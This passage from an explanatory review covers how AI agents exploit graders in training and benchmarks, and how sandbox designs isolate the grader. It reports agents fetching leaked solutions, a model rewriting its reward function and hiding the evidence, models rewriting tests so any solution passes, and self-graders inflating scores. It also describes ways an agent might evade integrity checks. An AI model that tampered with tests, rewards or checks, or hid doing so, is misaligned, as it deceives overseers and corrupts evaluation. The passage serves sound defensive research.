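Zheng and colleagues also estimated how many recorded exploits each form of isolation would have prevented. Running the grader in a separate environment, with a declared handoff, was by far the most effective. For each of the rules I1 to I4, it would have closed every recorded route in 82–95% of the tasks where agents had broken that rule. Blocking network access alone would have removed only about 2% of exposed routes, because most exploits were local. No form of isolation would have helped with I5 or I7, since both depend on how the grader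 interprets a result, not on who can reach it.

These estimates assume that an agent would not switch to another exploit, but agents in training do switch. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. In one coding environment, agents could find solutions in the project's version history. After the researchers removed that history, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched the project or its fix from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest.

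The agents had administrator access inside their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file there, including the tools that built and tested their work. The researchers therefore trusted nothing inside the sandbox. They kept reference answers on an outside server and added hidden tests to the sandbox only for grading. The server compared a listing of the build tools and graded files with one from before the agent started, and repeated the comparison after grading. Network restrictions also ran outside the sandbox.

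Zarov and colleagues explain why they rejected some simpler designs:

- Moving all grading to the outside server would run the agent's code next to the reference answers, on a machine that every session shares and that has network access.
- A separate sandbox for the submission limits what it can do but not what it contains, such as a table of memorised answers.
- Checking the checking tools from inside the sandbox is circular, because the agent may have replaced whatever does the checking.
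- If a failed isolation check cancelled the grade, an agent could disable the isolation and so avoid being graded.

"Outside the sandbox" should therefore mean a place that the agent can't reach and that keeps the submission away from the answers. The researchers' design is a compromise because some file listings still come from tools inside the sandbox. An agent could hide its changes by replacing several of those tools in a coordinated way, although the researchers have not seen this happen and their logs outside the sandbox would record it.

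They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The most common flaw, found in 60 environments, was leaking some form of the reference answer, usually through feedback or error messages. They discovered many types of exploit from agents' behavior during training, before any code review had found them.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks in which a language model grades the agent's work by inspecting and running it inside the agent's own container. To protect the grader, the benchmark stops any processes the agent left running, copies in the marking criteria only after the agent has finished, and takes the grade from the grader's own output instead of from a file. It also checks the grader program against its official release and flags signs of tampering. Zarov and colleagues' objection to circular checks would apply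 if an agent could replace the program that compares the grader with its official release.

In a related study, three candidate model graders agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of individual judgements, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). The model that does the actual grading was not among the three. When the three agreed with one another, the engineers saw their verdict before giving their own, which may have increased agreement. The study measured the graders' accuracy, not their resistance to an agent that tries to mislead them.

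### When the score trains the agent

A flaw in a benchmark may go unused, but if the benchmark is used for training, it rewards any agent that stumbles on the flaw. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early controlled study of this problem. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, beginning with flattery and later including a falsified checklist. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, which it had not seen during training. The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and hid the evidence in seven of those 45. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward function in 100,000 trials.

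Training the model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. The set-up was artificial because the researchers rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private place to plan. Anthropic said at the time that the study showed only that such generalisation was possible.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found much more frequent tampering without a curriculum of cheating. They trained two small models, with three and four billion parameters, on programming problems. The models could rewrite the tests, but nothing in the prompt suggested it. Both went through the same three phases:

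1. In about the first ten steps of training, they often rewrote the tests, but their solutions usually failed the new tests too.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and often failed.
3. They then returned to rewriting, this time with tests that any solution would pass, and this soon dominated training.

The pattern recurred in five repetitions with each model. When the problems were easier, the four-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, but the other model still went back to rewriting tests. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to training made both models return to rewriting tests sooner. Reward for honest solutions can therefore delay or prevent tampering, but an agent that fails at its task has a strong incentive to find another source of reward.

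Wu and Tang reduced tampering by measuring a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with shortcuts and giving less credit to attempts that showed it. They also point out that denying the agent permission to change the tests is generally simpler.

Some training methods let the model set its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that this can make manipulation the best policy. Suppose that an action always available to the agent gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r < 1 per step. With discount factor γ, always manipulating the reward is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), even if the agent does as well as possible afterwards. The difference is at least

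1/(1 − γ) − (r + γ/(1 − γ)) = 1 − r > 0

The tests used two language models with seven to eight billion parameters, which classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarised news articles. In one version of the training, each model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure.

On summaries, the average self-grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the self-grade set the reward, and by about 0.55 when it did not. The models were already overconfident, and tying reward to the self-grade widened the gap. One model largely stopped doing the task when its own grade was the reward. The other inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

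Self-grading violates the two-run formula because the same answer can earn different rewards, even though the agent has not broken into any system. If a shield fixed the grade at a single value, the agent could not learn from it, so the designers need another source of reward.

### Judging a claim that a grader is protected

Someone assessing such a claim can work through these questions in order, since the later ones are hard to answer without the earlier ones.

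1. What lies between the agent's actions and the recorded score? This requires an inventory of the grader, its settings and libraries, the network, the software that manages the container, and any people or models who judge the work. The task files alone are not enough.
2. What counts as a violation? Look for a written list of protected material, permitted sources, permitted submissions and legitimate changes to the grader, dated before the runs.
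3. Does the claim concern one run or several? A log can support a claim that the agent never changed the grader. A claim that reward depends only on the task needs comparisons between runs, a check of two copies of the model, or a proof from single-run rules.
4. Can the agent reach the grader, or the shield that protects it? Configuration files show what the builders intended. Better evidence comes from attempts to reach both from inside the sandbox, with the agent's actual permissions.
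5. What can a submission do when the grader opens it? The builders should list everything the grader loads or runs from the submission, and test it with submissions that try to change the result.
6. Where do the labels come from? Logs should come from outside the agent's reach. If a language model supplies a label, its developers should report its error rate on text written to mislead it.
7. What happens when something fails? Ask for tests with crashes, timeouts and malformed output. None of them should produce a pass or let the agent escape a low score.
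8. Does honest work still pass, and does worthless work fail? This takes results for several different honest solutions, the rate of false alarms, and the scores of empty or constant submissions.
9. How hard has anyone tried to break it? The strongest evidence is a search by a capable attacker who knows the defences, including an agent trained against the grader. The report should state how much effort went into the search, and someone should repeat it after each fix.
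10. Does the evidence apply to the current system? The builders should name the versions they tested and show regular audits of real runs, because a new model may find an exploit that earlier ones missed.
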